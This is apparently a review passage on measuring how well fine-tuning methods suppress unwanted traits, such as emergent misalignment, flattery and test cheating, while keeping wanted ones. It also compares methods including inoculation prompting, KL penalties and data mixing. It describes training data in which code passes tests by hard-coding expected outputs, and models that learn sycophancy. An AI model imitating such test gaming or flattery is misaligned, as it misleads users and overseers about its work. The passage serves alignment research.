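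Tuning can reverse earlier judgements of a method. Wang and colleagues re-examined gradient difference, an older unlearning method that raises the loss on unwanted data and lowers it on data worth keeping. Earlier work had often judged methods of this type ineffective. They tuned the balance between the two losses and compared the tuned method with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a newer method that lowers the probability of unwanted answers relative to the original model. The task was to forget a tenth of a set of facts about invented authors. They scored memory by how little of an answer the model needed to see to complete the rest, with 0 meaning that it had forgotten. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, both methods scored about 0.777 on the other facts, but gradient difference cut memory of the unwanted facts from 0.83 to 0.10, and NPO only to 0.37. In the smaller Phi-1.5, NPO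 removed more of the unwanted facts but retained slightly less of the others.

### What "on the frontier" means

Papers often report that a new method is on the Pareto frontier, which is a weak claim. The result with the highest suppression is on the frontier, however little it retains, unless another result ties with it and retains more. The same reasoning applies to the result with the highest retention, so even the untrained model, at (0, 1), qualifies.

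Whether a method is on the Pareto frontier also depends on which methods it is compared with. In Riché and colleagues' plot of the average over nine setups, inoculation prompting and preventative steering are on the frontier of the four older methods, but neither is on it once the adapter family is added. Almost any method can be on the frontier if a study compares it only with weak ones. Being on the frontier means even less when more axes are added, because a method that is worse on both retention and suppression can stay there by being slightly more coherent.

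Some authors use the term more loosely. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, write that any unlearning method "lies on a Pareto frontier". In the strict sense, many methods lie behind the frontier, and comparisons are meant to identify them. They also count a data selection method as an improvement if it strengthens forgetting without "disproportionate" loss of retention, whereas a true Pareto improvement allows no loss.

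"Method A dominates method B" is a much stronger claim because it specifies which method A is compared with and holds however much weight a developer gives each trait. For two curves, it means that for every point on B's curve, some point on A's is at least as good on both axes, and that the reverse is not true. Curves often cross, and then neither method dominates.

### Reducing a curve to a number

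When curves cross, ranking the methods requires a summary score. The simplest is the difference score, the gap between the two traits, which Riché and colleagues also use to pick variants. On these axes it equals retention + suppression − 1. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) ranks unlearning methods by a score of this type, which falls to zero when the damage to other knowledge cancels out the forgetting. A weighted sum, w · retention + (1 − w) · suppression, generalises the difference score by letting one trait count for more.

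Both scores treat 0.1 of suppression as worth the same amount of retention everywhere on the plot. Multiplying the two coordinates avoids that assumption and penalises lopsided results. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) does this after correcting for guessing. On a four-option test where chance gives 25%, an accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6. If one method is at (1, 0.4) and another is at (0.65, 0.65), the first has the higher difference score (0.4 against 0.3), but the second has the higher product (0.42 against 0.40).

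The product of a result's two scores is the area of the rectangle between the origin and the point. Hypervolume extends this to several points by measuring the total area their rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. For a method with results at (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9), each rectangle has an area of 0.54, and they overlap in a square of 0.36, so the hypervolume is 0.54 + 0.54 − 0.36 = 0.72. A third result at (0.75, 0.8) adds the area that only it covers, (0.75 − 0.6) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.03, which raises the total to 0.75.

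Hypervolume is useful because a set of results that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume, as Guerreiro and colleagues explain. Trivial results also add nothing to it, because the rectangle for the untrained model at (0, 1) has no width. But hypervolume depends on the reference point, the corner from which the area is measured. *R2 v2* (2024), a paper on measuring optimisation methods, notes that a distant reference point favours results at the edges of the frontier, while a close one excludes some results entirely.

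The last common summary fixes one axis and compares methods on the other. For example, a developer who needs suppression of at least 0.8 can compare how much each method retains at that level. Unlearning researchers more often fix retention. Wang and colleagues pick the largest α in their weight average that keeps a chosen share of the original model's retention, then compare how much each method removed. *GRU* (2025) repeats this at 85%, 90% and 95%, which guards against relying on a ranking that holds at only one level. Sondej and colleagues instead stop each method once the model's outputs on ordinary text differ from the original model's by a fixed amount.

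These summaries can lead to different conclusions about the same results. In the table below, method A has results (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9), and method B has one result, (0.8, 0.8).

| Summary | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best difference score | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Best weighted sum, retention counting three times as much | 0.825 | 0.80 | A |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.72 | 0.64 | A |
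| Hypervolume from (0.5, 0.5) | 0.07 | 0.09 | B |
| Retention at suppression of at least 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |
| Retention at suppression of at least 0.85 | 0.6 | none | A |

Method A has the larger hypervolume from the origin partly because it has two points. This is another reason not to use hypervolume to compare a method that has a strength setting with one that doesn't. Moving the reference point to (0.5, 0.5) reverses the order, because area below half retention or half suppression no longer counts.

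### How much suppression is worth

None of these tools can determine how much retention a developer should give up for more suppression. That depends on the harm that the undesired trait does, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that after ordinary training a share d of answers show the desired trait and a share u show the undesired one. Each desired answer is worth v and each undesired one does harm c. The average value of an answer is then

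v · d · retention − c · u · (1 − suppression)

so one unit of suppression is worth cu / vd units of retention. If the traits are French and capital letters, both might appear in 90% of answers, and a reader might find capitals a quarter as bad as French is good. Suppression is then worth only 0.25 as much as retention, and the developer should prefer (0.9, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.9). If the undesired trait is dangerous medical advice that appears in 20% of answers and does 50 times as much harm as a good answer does good, suppression is worth about 11 times as much as retention, and the preference reverses.

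This assumes that harm adds up answer by answer, which is not true of every trait. If the danger is that someone obtains instructions for a weapon, one answer may be enough, and the person can keep asking. If ordinary training produces the undesired trait in 20% of answers, suppression of 0.6 lowers the rate to 8% and suppression of 0.9 lowers it to 2%. If each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times is almost certain to succeed at the 8% rate and still has an 87% chance at the 2% rate.

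## Putting scores from different experiments on one scale

Most studies test a method in several setups, because one that retains French and suppresses capitals may still fail on medical advice. Researchers then want a single result for the whole set, but averaging the raw scores gives a misleading one.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* reports raw scores from 0 to 100 for six setups. The desired trait is answering in French in one setup and conditional guidance, meaning advice that links a circumstance to an action, in another. Models trained on only 250 clean examples, which show the desired trait without the undesired one, scored 63.8 on French and 67.6 on conditional guidance. Untrained models scored 1.2 and 63.8, and models trained on a full set of clean data scored 67.1 and 87.1. Training on the 250 examples therefore produced 95% of the gain from full clean data on French and 16% of the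 gain on conditional guidance.

When researchers compare two methods on the same setups, the untrained scores cancel out, but the setups still differ in how much training can raise the score. Full clean training added 98 points in a setup where the desired trait was opening with a self-introduction, and 23 points in one where it was conditional guidance. Losing half of the gain in the first setup lowers a method's raw average over six setups by about 8 points, while losing half in the second lowers it by about 2. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes the same effect in machine learning benchmarks, where simple averaging gives more weight to tasks with more room for improvement.

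Researchers who train programs to play video games faced this problem earlier, because a good score in one Atari game may be a terrible one in another. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) rescales each game's score by subtracting a minimum and dividing by the difference between the maximum and the minimum. A later convention assigns 0 to the score of a player that moves at random and 1 to the score of an average human.

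### Normalising against reference models

Riché and colleagues apply this idea to each trait, using three reference models per setup: the untrained model, a model trained on clean data, and a model trained in the ordinary way on the mixed data that show both traits. With D for the raw desired-trait score and U for the raw undesired-trait score, they compute

desired = clip[(D_method − D_untrained) / (D_clean − D_untrained)]

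undesired = clip[(U_method − U_untrained) / (U_mixed − U_untrained)]

score = desired − undesired

Clipping replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. The normalised desired score is what earlier sections called retention. A desired score of 1 means the method taught as much of the desired trait as clean data would have. An undesired score of 1 means the method did not reduce the undesired trait.

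In one experiment, Riché and colleagues also report a suppression strength:

suppression strength = (U_mixed − U_method) / (U_mixed − U_untrained)

Before clipping, suppression is 1 minus the normalised undesired score. The combined score therefore equals retention + suppression − 1, which is the difference score from the previous section.

Two setups with invented numbers illustrate the calculation. The upper reference is the clean-trained model for the desired trait and the mixed-trained model for the undesired trait.

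| Setup | Trait | Untrained | Upper reference | Method | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Desired | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| A | Undesired | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B | Desired | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| B | Undesired | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The method scores 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 in setup A and 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 in setup B, an average of 0.425. Raw rates make suppression look better in B, where 5% of answers show the undesired trait, than in A, where 15% do. Normalising reverses this order, because the method removed four fifths of the increase in the undesired trait in A and only half in B.

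### Small denominators

In setup B, a raw gap of three points between the method and the untrained model became half the scale. Rescaling magnifies measurement error by the same factor. If the researchers judged 480 answers, as Riché and colleagues do in their emergent misalignment setups, a measured rate of 5% would have a standard error of about one point, which is a sixth of the scale in B. In A, the standard error would be 1.6 points, about a thirtieth of the scale.

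The reference models' results also contain errors. If the mixed-trained model in B had scored 7% instead of 8%, the method's undesired score would be 0.60, and at 9% it would be 0.43. An error like this multiplies every method's undesired score in the setup by the same factor, so it doesn't change the methods' order on that trait, but it changes how much the setup contributes to an average.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a ratio of the same form to measure how well researchers can read a model's knowledge from its internal activations. The ratio was noisy and could become arbitrarily large when the floor and ceiling were close together, so the paper averages the raw scores before taking the ratio. For the undesired trait in setups A and B, this gives (0.10 + 0.03) / (0.50 + 0.06) = 0.23, compared with 0.35 from averaging the two ratios. The result is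 more stable, but setup A supplies 89% of the denominator and so dominates the result, which is the problem normalisation was meant to solve.

Researchers can also leave out setups in which the two references are nearly equal. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) does this with a similar ratio, which is undefined when its two references are equal. This seems reasonable here too, because when ordinary training barely teaches the undesired trait, there is little need for a method to suppress it. Researchers should choose the cut-off before seeing the results, so that they can't use it to drop inconvenient setups.

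Riché and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid small denominators. They tuned the training settings by hand so that mixed data would teach both traits strongly, clean data would teach the desired trait strongly, and the answers would stay coherent. Their averages therefore describe cases where ordinary training goes badly wrong, and are less useful to a developer whose mixed data cause only a mild side effect.

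### What clipping hides

Riché and colleagues give three reasons for clipping. It stops an extreme value in one setup from dominating the average. It avoids further penalising a method that produces more of the undesired trait than ordinary training, because a developer could leave that method out. It also gives no extra credit to a method that produces more of the desired trait than clean training, because the aim is selective generalisation, not amplification.

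A single extreme score can distort an average. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found two game-playing programs with normalised scores above 50 on a single Atari game, where an average human scores 1. A score of 50 adds 0.9 to an average over 55 games. Clipping scores at 1 limits this effect and also prevents high scores in some setups from offsetting low scores in others. Retention of 1.4 in one setup and 0.6 in another averages 1.0 without clipping, as if the method had matched clean training in both, but 0.8 with clipping.

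The same cancellation can occur between the questions of a single test, and clipping doesn't prevent it there because it is applied after the questions are averaged. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) studies methods for undoing the effect of test questions that leaked into the training data. If a method leaves scores on half of the questions above a clean model's and pushes scores on the other half below by the same amount, the average gap is zero, although the method hasn't restored the clean model's score on any question.

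*Don't Inoculate Everything* uses the same normalisation, and its scores show what clipping removes. The paper's own method scored 90.2 on conditional guidance, above the clean reference of 87.1, so its unclipped retention was 1.13. Clipping would reduce this to 1, which perhaps doesn't matter. In the setup where the desired trait was technical terminology, the models trained on 250 clean examples scored 34.2, below the untrained model's 48.9. Their unclipped retention was −0.43, which means that training had damaged the trait, but clipping this to 0 would make it look as if training had left the trait unchanged. In the sycophancy setup, the paper's method reduced the undesired trait from the untrained model's 27.8 to 22.9, and clipping would also hide this improvement by setting the value to 0.

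The argument that a developer could leave out a harmful method holds for developers who have tested the method on their own task, but not for those who pick one from a published average. Suppose a method removes the undesired trait completely in one setup and doubles the rise caused by ordinary training in another. The unclipped undesired scores are 0 and 2, which average 1, the same as ordinary training. Clipping changes the scores to 0 and 1, which average 0.5 and make the method appear to halve the problem.

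Clipping also biases results near the ends of the scale. If a method's true retention is exactly 1 in two setups, and chance makes the measured values 0.9 and 1.1, the clipped average is 0.95, which understates the method's retention. Averaging several runs before clipping, as *Don't Inoculate Everything* does, reduces this bias.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This limits the influence of outliers without altering any value, but for undesired behaviour the discarded runs include the worst failures. Agarwal and colleagues also use a measure that caps scores at 1, on the stated assumption that improvements beyond that point are not very important.

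### Weights and exchange rates

A plain average of normalised scores gives every setup equal weight. Setup B, where ordinary training makes 6 more answers in every 100 show the undesired trait, counts as much as setup A, where it makes 50 more do so. The method's average suppression is 0.65, but over 100 answers in each setup it prevents 43 of the 56 additional undesired answers, or 77%. The 77% figure is the right one if each undesired answer does the same harm, and 0.65 is right if the setups are samples of the different problems a developer might face.

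Raw averages are appropriate when the experiments measure the same undesired trait in the same way. *Don't Inoculate Everything* averages its emergent misalignment rates without normalising them, because all three setups involved use the same questions, judge and thresholds.

Equal weighting also makes the average depend on which setups the researchers included. Of the nine in Riché and colleagues' average, four have emergent misalignment as the undesired trait, and two of those four use training data from the same source. *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, a summary of the paper, notes that three of the nine were designed to be hard for inoculation prompting. Including them is defensible because the new method is partly meant to handle such cases, but it affects the ranking. If a method scored 0.6 in six ordinary setups and 0.1 in three hard ones, its average would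 be 0.43. If two of the hard setups were dropped, it would be 0.53.

The combined score weights the two traits equally on the normalised scale, but their relative weight in raw points differs between setups. A tenth of each scale is 6 points of the desired trait and 5 points of the undesired one in setup A, and 7 points and 0.6 points in setup B. One undesired answer therefore cancels out about 1.2 desired answers in A and nearly 12 in B. These ratios result from how strongly ordinary training happened to teach each trait rather than from a deliberate choice.

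### The clean-data reference

The upper reference for the desired trait is a model trained on clean data. Riché and colleagues can build this model because they create their own data. For a setup with French answers and bad advice about extreme sports, they had a language model produce a second, harmless set of French answers. Developers usually have no such set in practice. *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes the clean data set as "assumed to be unavailable" in the problem it studies.

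Researchers can compute the desired half of the score in a benchmark, but a developer usually can't compute it in practice. Suppression strength needs only the untrained model and the mixed-trained one, which any developer can produce.

Using the mixed-trained model as the upper reference for both traits would remove the difficulty, but mixed data can teach the desired trait much less well than clean data. In the French setup of *Don't Inoculate Everything*, where the answers were also in capitals, the mixed-trained model scored 27.5 on French and the clean-trained model scored 67.1. Inoculation prompting on the same mixed data scored 53.3. Measured against the mixed-trained model, that would be a retention of almost 2. Clipping would reduce this and every better result to 1.

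A small clean data set is also an unreliable reference. Training on the 250 clean examples produced nearly as much French as training on the full set, but in a setup about historical context it scored 40.0 on the desired trait, against 81.9 for the full set. Repeating the examples about 20 times helped on average, but in the financial advice setup it corrupted so many answers that the researchers had to exclude 287 of 600.

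The choice of reference can reverse a ranking. Suppose that clean data raise the desired trait by 0.66 and mixed data by 0.26 in a French setup, as in the scores above, while both raise it by 0.80 in a different setup. Method P gains 0.25 in the French setup and 0.50 in the other, while method Q gains 0.15 and 0.66. Dividing each gain by the clean-data gain in the same setup gives an average of 0.50 for P and 0.53 for Q. Dividing by the mixed-data gain instead gives 0.79 for P and 0.70 for Q.

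*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) describes this problem in comparisons of computer speed, where the choice of baseline can change the ranking if researchers take the arithmetic mean of normalised values. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values, avoids this problem. Changing an upper reference multiplies every method's value in that setup by the same factor, so the order of the geometric means stays the same. P ranks above Q by geometric mean with either reference.

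The geometric mean is zero if any value is zero, and clipping produces exact zeros. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which combines three measures of how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces zeros with 0.000000001 before averaging. For a method that scores 0.8 in eight setups and zero in a ninth, this gives a geometric mean of 0.08. Replacing the zero with 0.001 instead gives 0.38. The result therefore depends mostly on an arbitrary constant. The arithmetic mean is 0.71.

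Even the clean-trained model does not reach the ideal corner of the plot. In the setup where the undesired trait was a poetic style, the untrained model scored 7.1 for that style, the clean-trained model 19.6 and the mixed-trained model 71.6. The clean-trained model's undesired score is therefore 0.19, and its combined score is 0.81. A method could score higher than the clean-trained model by suppressing the increase in poetic style that also occurs with clean data.

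### What a mean frontier claims

Researchers often average the normalised results over all setups and draw the Pareto frontier through the averages. Another invented example shows how much the averaged frontier can differ from the results in the separate setups. Each pair gives the desired score, where higher is better, and then the undesired score, where lower is better.

| Method | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Mean |
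|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| B | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| M | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |

Method A dominates M in setup 1, and B dominates M in setup 2, so M is not on the frontier in either setup. But when each method's scores are averaged across the two setups, M dominates both A and B, so it is the only method on the frontier of average scores.

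A method can also be on the frontier in every setup but dominated on average. Suppose method N has (retention, undesired behaviour) scores of (0.9, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.0) in two setups, while method X has (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1). N is on the frontier in both, because it has the highest retention in the first and the least undesired behaviour in the second. On average, X dominates N, with (0.75, 0.10) against (0.55, 0.30).

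A mean frontier therefore applies to a developer who must choose one method in advance. If the developer is equally likely to face each tested setup, and the relative value of the two traits is the same in all of them, then M is the best choice whatever that relative value is. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) calls the algorithm with the best overall performance the single best solver. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical selector that picks the best algorithm for each case. In the table, M is the single best solver, with a combined score of 0.6. The virtual best solver would choose A in setup 1 and B in setup 2, for a score of 0.8.

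Whether the gap of 0.2 matters depends on whether the developer can tell which setup they are in. A developer who can train with both A and B and measure both traits has little reason to use M. Riché and colleagues write that the choice has to come before training on the task and is difficult, which favours the single best solver. Their averages mix the two ideas, however, because they choose the strength of the KL penalty separately for each setup. The penalty's average point therefore does not correspond to any single strength a developer could have picked beforehand.

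A developer with a hard limit may also rank the methods differently than their average scores would suggest. If a model can be released only if its undesired score is at most 0.15, method A produces such a model in one of the two setups and method M in neither.

Averages can also hide complete failures. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tests the removal of single tasks from models that control robots. All five removals succeeded, and the models kept an average of 52% of their original performance on the other tasks. The average for individual removals ranged from 4% to 78%, and four of the five reduced performance on at least one unrelated task to zero.

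Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting, for every threshold, the share of runs that score above it. In the table, M's combined score is above 0.5 in both setups, and A's and B's are each above 0.5 in one. A and B each still score above 0.7 in one setup, but M doesn't in either.

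## Fine-tuning experiments with a wanted and an unwanted behaviour

Most direct comparisons between these methods come from small fine-tuning experiments of two kinds. In narrow-lesson experiments, a model learns one bad habit in one subject, and the researchers try to stop the habit from spreading to other subjects. In two-trait experiments, a model learns two unrelated traits from the same examples, and the researchers try to let one spread without the other. The KL penalty did best in an early narrow-lesson comparison and worst in the broadest two-trait comparison.

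### Keeping a lesson narrow

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven methods: mixing in alignment data, the KL penalty, the representation constraint, gradient projection, DPO, Safe LoRA and O-LoRA. They deliberately limited the alignment data to less than a quarter of the training data. It covered only some of the situations in which bad behaviour appeared, because a real developer can't foresee all of them.

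The first experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on harmful medical advice. The aim was a model that gives bad medical advice but behaves well everywhere else. The bad advice stands in for behaviour that is useful in one context and harmful in others. The alignment data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Before fine-tuning, the model never scored below 80 on the judge's 100-point alignment scale, so the researchers counted every answer below 80 as misaligned. The resulting misalignment rates are therefore not comparable with those from studies that use the more common threshold of 30.

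Mixing in the alignment examples made behaviour on general questions slightly worse. Giving these examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical lesson. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, and results varied little between runs. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods, and O-LoRA did so badly that the researchers left it off their plots. They add that other researchers, working independently with the same medical data, also found the KL penalty better than mixing.

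A model may need this kind of help to learn a narrow lesson because the broad version is easier to learn. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that general misalignment takes smaller weight changes than misalignment in one subject and is a more stable result of training. A penalty on changed answers outside medicine raises the training loss of the broad solution. However, Soligo's team found that the misalignment spread after a little more training without the penalty.

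The second experiment is closer to ordinary skills training. Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, another small model, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the training replies always confirmed them. Training improved the model's arithmetic, including on remainder problems, which were not in the training data. It also made the model more likely to confirm wrong answers, especially in mathematics but also about capital cities and medicine. To exclude cases where the model simply didn't know the answer, the researchers counted only questions that it answered correctly when asked directly.

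In this experiment, the alignment data showed the assistant correcting users who were wrong about capital cities. The KL penalty and the representation constraint both looked promising, but gradient projection had the best position on the plot. The 95% intervals over six seeds were wide, even for ordinary fine-tuning, so the ranking of these methods is uncertain. The researchers' summary, that a simple KL penalty outperforms more sophisticated methods, fits the medical experiment better than this one.

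### How good the alignment data are

In the arithmetic experiment, the alignment data prevented flattery on greatest-common-divisor problems only when its corrections were about greatest common divisors, not more distant subjects. A developer therefore can't assume that a few good examples from one subject will prevent unwanted behaviour in others.

Azarbal and colleagues studied this further with a toy task. They first trained Gemma to assign one of three colours to a point on a plane, based on the point's position and the category of an accompanying word. There were seven categories, including foods, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. Gemma learned the rule perfectly. The researchers then trained it on positive emotions alone, with the colours changed, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

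Adding 20 examples with one word from another category restored the rule for that word, but usually not for other words in the same category. With five words, accuracy improved across the category and began to improve in categories missing from the added data. The rule recovered most easily for random strings, which have the least in common with positive emotions, and least for negative emotions. Alignment data may therefore need to be most thorough for subjects similar to those in the new training data.

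A commenter on the post questioned the large gap between the KL penalty and mixing, expecting the two methods to behave similarly if the original model wrote the alignment answers. The commenter also could not see how examples of good behaviour would make a model less aligned. The team replied that the original model had not written the answers, so mixing taught the model the patterns of that data set, while the KL penalty kept it close to its earlier behaviour. The examples also came from a collection of paired answers, one preferred to the other, and some of the preferred answers were not very good. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the KL penalty can work with poor alignment data than that it beats mixing when the data are good.

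Kaczér and colleagues' later comparison supports this reading. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful data sets, each with 5,400 training examples, covering insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. For the mixing methods they added 5% more examples, about 270, close to the number Azarbal and colleagues used. The table gives averages over the four data sets, calculated from the reported scores. The second column shows how much each method cut broad misalignment compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The third shows the rate of harmful answers in the subject the model was trained on, as a share of the rate after ordinary fine-tuning.

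| Method | Broad misalignment removed | Narrow lesson retained | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 100% | 18% |
| Representation constraint | 2% | 101% | 18% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42% | 93% | 14% |
| Mixing, random examples | 87% | 99% | 18% |
| Mixing, answers from the original model | 88% | 102% | 14% |
| KL penalty | 92% | 49% | 1% |
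| Mixing, selected examples | 94% | 102% | 13% |
| Preventative steering | 97% | 53% | 4% |

Mixing in random harmless examples removed most of the broad misalignment here, although it had removed none in the earlier medical experiment. Having the original model write the answers reduced incoherence but hardly changed the suppression. The earlier failure is therefore unlikely to be due to who wrote the answers, and more likely to be due to their quality or variety. Azarbal and colleagues similarly found that a more varied set of safety examples worked better in the mix than their alignment examples. The two studies used different models and thresholds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

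Kaczér and colleagues recommend mixing with selected examples, because it was the only approach that suppressed nearly all the broad misalignment, retained the narrow lesson and did not reduce coherence. Selection also worked across subjects. When they chose examples for the insecure-code data using models misaligned on medical, legal and security advice, the broad misalignment rate still fell from 4.0% to 0.3%. These scores mostly come from single runs, and that drop involves few answers, so small differences between the leading methods are weak evidence that one is better.

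In Kaczér and colleagues' study, the KL penalty halved how much the model learned of the narrow task, whereas in Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment it gave one of the best trade-offs. The results probably differ because Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the harmful training examples, while Azarbal and colleagues applied it to the alignment examples, which left the model freer to change its medical answers.

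### Teaching two traits at once

Tan and colleagues showed that the same data can teach either of two traits, depending on the training prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the capitalised Spanish maths answers described earlier, using two prompts. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish in the test but often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt was an instruction to write in capitals, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

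The separation was imperfect because asking for Spanish during training also reduced how much the model learned to use capitals. The researchers could not explain this side effect, which did not occur when they repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B.

Another experiment tested whether the prompt's meaning was responsible for the effect. Qwen2.5-7B was first trained to write in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." It was then fine-tuned on capitalised Spanish answers, with one of the two names in the prompt. "You are Bob." stopped Spanish from spreading about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did. The name has no inherent connection to Spanish, so the effect must come from what the model had learned to associate with it. "You are Alice." also reduced the spread of capitals, but less than an explicit request did.

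The wording of the prompt mattered in realistic cases too. For insecure code, a prompt warning that the model's code often contains subtle errors reduced emergent misalignment, but a placebo prompt of similar form with no mention of errors did not. The general prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment that three data sets caused in GPT-4.1, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues used almost the same words on Qwen2.5-7B and reduced emergent misalignment by only 42%, though the prompt worked better on a 32-billion-parameter version. Riché and colleagues found a likely reason. This kind of prompt often fails to draw misbehaviour from models that have not yet had the harmful fine-tuning, perhaps because the models refuse.

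Wichers and colleagues paired useful skills with hidden flaws, which is closer to what a developer might face than a choice between Spanish and capitals. They ran at least five seeds in most cases, with four settings:

- In a coding setting, the training answers passed the one test shown in the prompt by returning its expected result. Asked for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor, with 10 as the test case, the answer simply returned 2.
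- In a set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned ambience had a high score, and every other review had a low one. The test data reversed this pattern.
- The arithmetic setting came from Azarbal and colleagues, and again taught the model to agree with users who were always right.
- In the last setting, the model learned from 24,000 replies to Reddit posts, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic.

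Inoculation prompting reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings. In the coding setting, two of the four prompts produced a model that solved more problems than the untrained one, although every training answer was a cheat. The researchers think the model learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these answers without learning to cheat. In the arithmetic setting, most prompts that told the model to treat the user as correct reduced flattery, while results became slightly worse on greatest common divisors and better on remainders. In the Reddit setting, four of five prompts reduced toxicity, and the replies became slightly more persuasive.

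Unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", did much worse, so a change of prompt between training and testing doesn't explain the whole effect. Small changes to a relevant prompt could also make it fail. In the arithmetic setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked well, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct." worked much less well.

The results also supported the team's advice to screen prompts on the model before training. Prompts that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better during it, with correlations of 0.57 for arithmetic, 0.57 for coding with the Mixtral model, 0.69 for the Reddit replies and 0.90 for the reviews. Screening failed for Qwen 2 7B, a base model, because none of the prompts made it cheat before training, although some worked well during training.

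That last result is hard to reconcile with the simple formula that a prompt prevents a model from learning a behaviour only to the extent that the prompt already elicits it. The model may have learned to follow the inoculation instruction during the same fine-tuning run. Or it may have learned to cheat only when the instruction was present, though the weak results for unrelated instructions suggest that the instruction's meaning also mattered.

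Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss in performance across the settings when they added inoculation prompts to clean data, which did not contain the unwanted behaviour. The one drawback they report is that the model trained on clean Reddit data became worse at following instructions in general.

### Inoculating only some examples

When only part of a data set shows the undesired trait, a developer can add the inoculation prompt to that part alone. Tan and colleagues tried this on maths answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. Without an inoculation prompt, the model answered about 60% of test requests in Spanish and about 40% in French. When they added a prompt asking for Spanish to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French. Asking for French in only the French examples had the opposite effect.

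In that experiment no example showed both languages, which makes the traits easy to separate. A small experiment with Qwen2.5-7B instead used data in which every answer showed a desired trait, either writing in capitals or citing sources, and half the answers also showed an undesired one (malice, invented facts or flattery). Inoculating only that half suppressed malice, for example, about as well as inoculating every answer, and the model learned to write in capitals more consistently. The choice made almost no difference to how well it learned to cite sources. The experiment used one training run per condition, and the language model that added the citations may have invented some, which would teach Qwen to make up facts.

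*Don't Inoculate Everything* deals with the harder case in which nearly all examples show both traits and the developer can identify only a few clean ones. Its method, stratified inoculation prompting, adds the inoculation prompt to the mixed examples and gives the clean ones a variety of ordinary prompts. It also repeats the clean examples, which are 5% of the data, until they make up a quarter of the training data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that, on average over six setups with three seeds each, this retained more of the desired trait and less of the undesired one than inoculating every example.

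In control experiments, repeating the clean examples while keeping the inoculation prompt on every example improved both measures, but less than the full method did. Giving the clean examples ordinary prompts without repeating them also improved both. The clean examples also had to show the desired trait. In the French and capitals setup, replacing the clean French answers with answers that were neither French nor in capitals left the model using hardly more French than before training. Most of its training answers were still in French, but every French answer came with the inoculation prompt.

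The undesired trait increased substantially when mixed examples were mistakenly sorted as clean, but hardly changed when clean examples mistakenly received the inoculation prompt. When a developer is unsure whether an example is clean, using the prompt is therefore safer.

### Nine setups compared

Riché and colleagues ran the broadest two-trait comparison, with nine setups and models from five families:

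| Model | Desired trait | Undesired trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terminology | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
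| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B (base model) | Capital letters | Flattery |

The emergent misalignment setups have a different criterion for success from the narrow-lesson experiments. In the French extreme-sports setup, for example, the model should learn to use French everywhere, and the researchers do not reward it for giving dangerous advice about sports.

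On the normalised averages, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the undesired trait strongly but retained less of the desired trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The gated version (GIA) retained about as much as steering and suppressed more. The complementary-gated version (CGIA) retained about as much as ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data, with suppression similar to steering. Among the older methods, inoculation prompting and steering gave the best trade-offs, followed by CAFT. The KL penalty did worst overall, even with the best of three strengths chosen for each setup.

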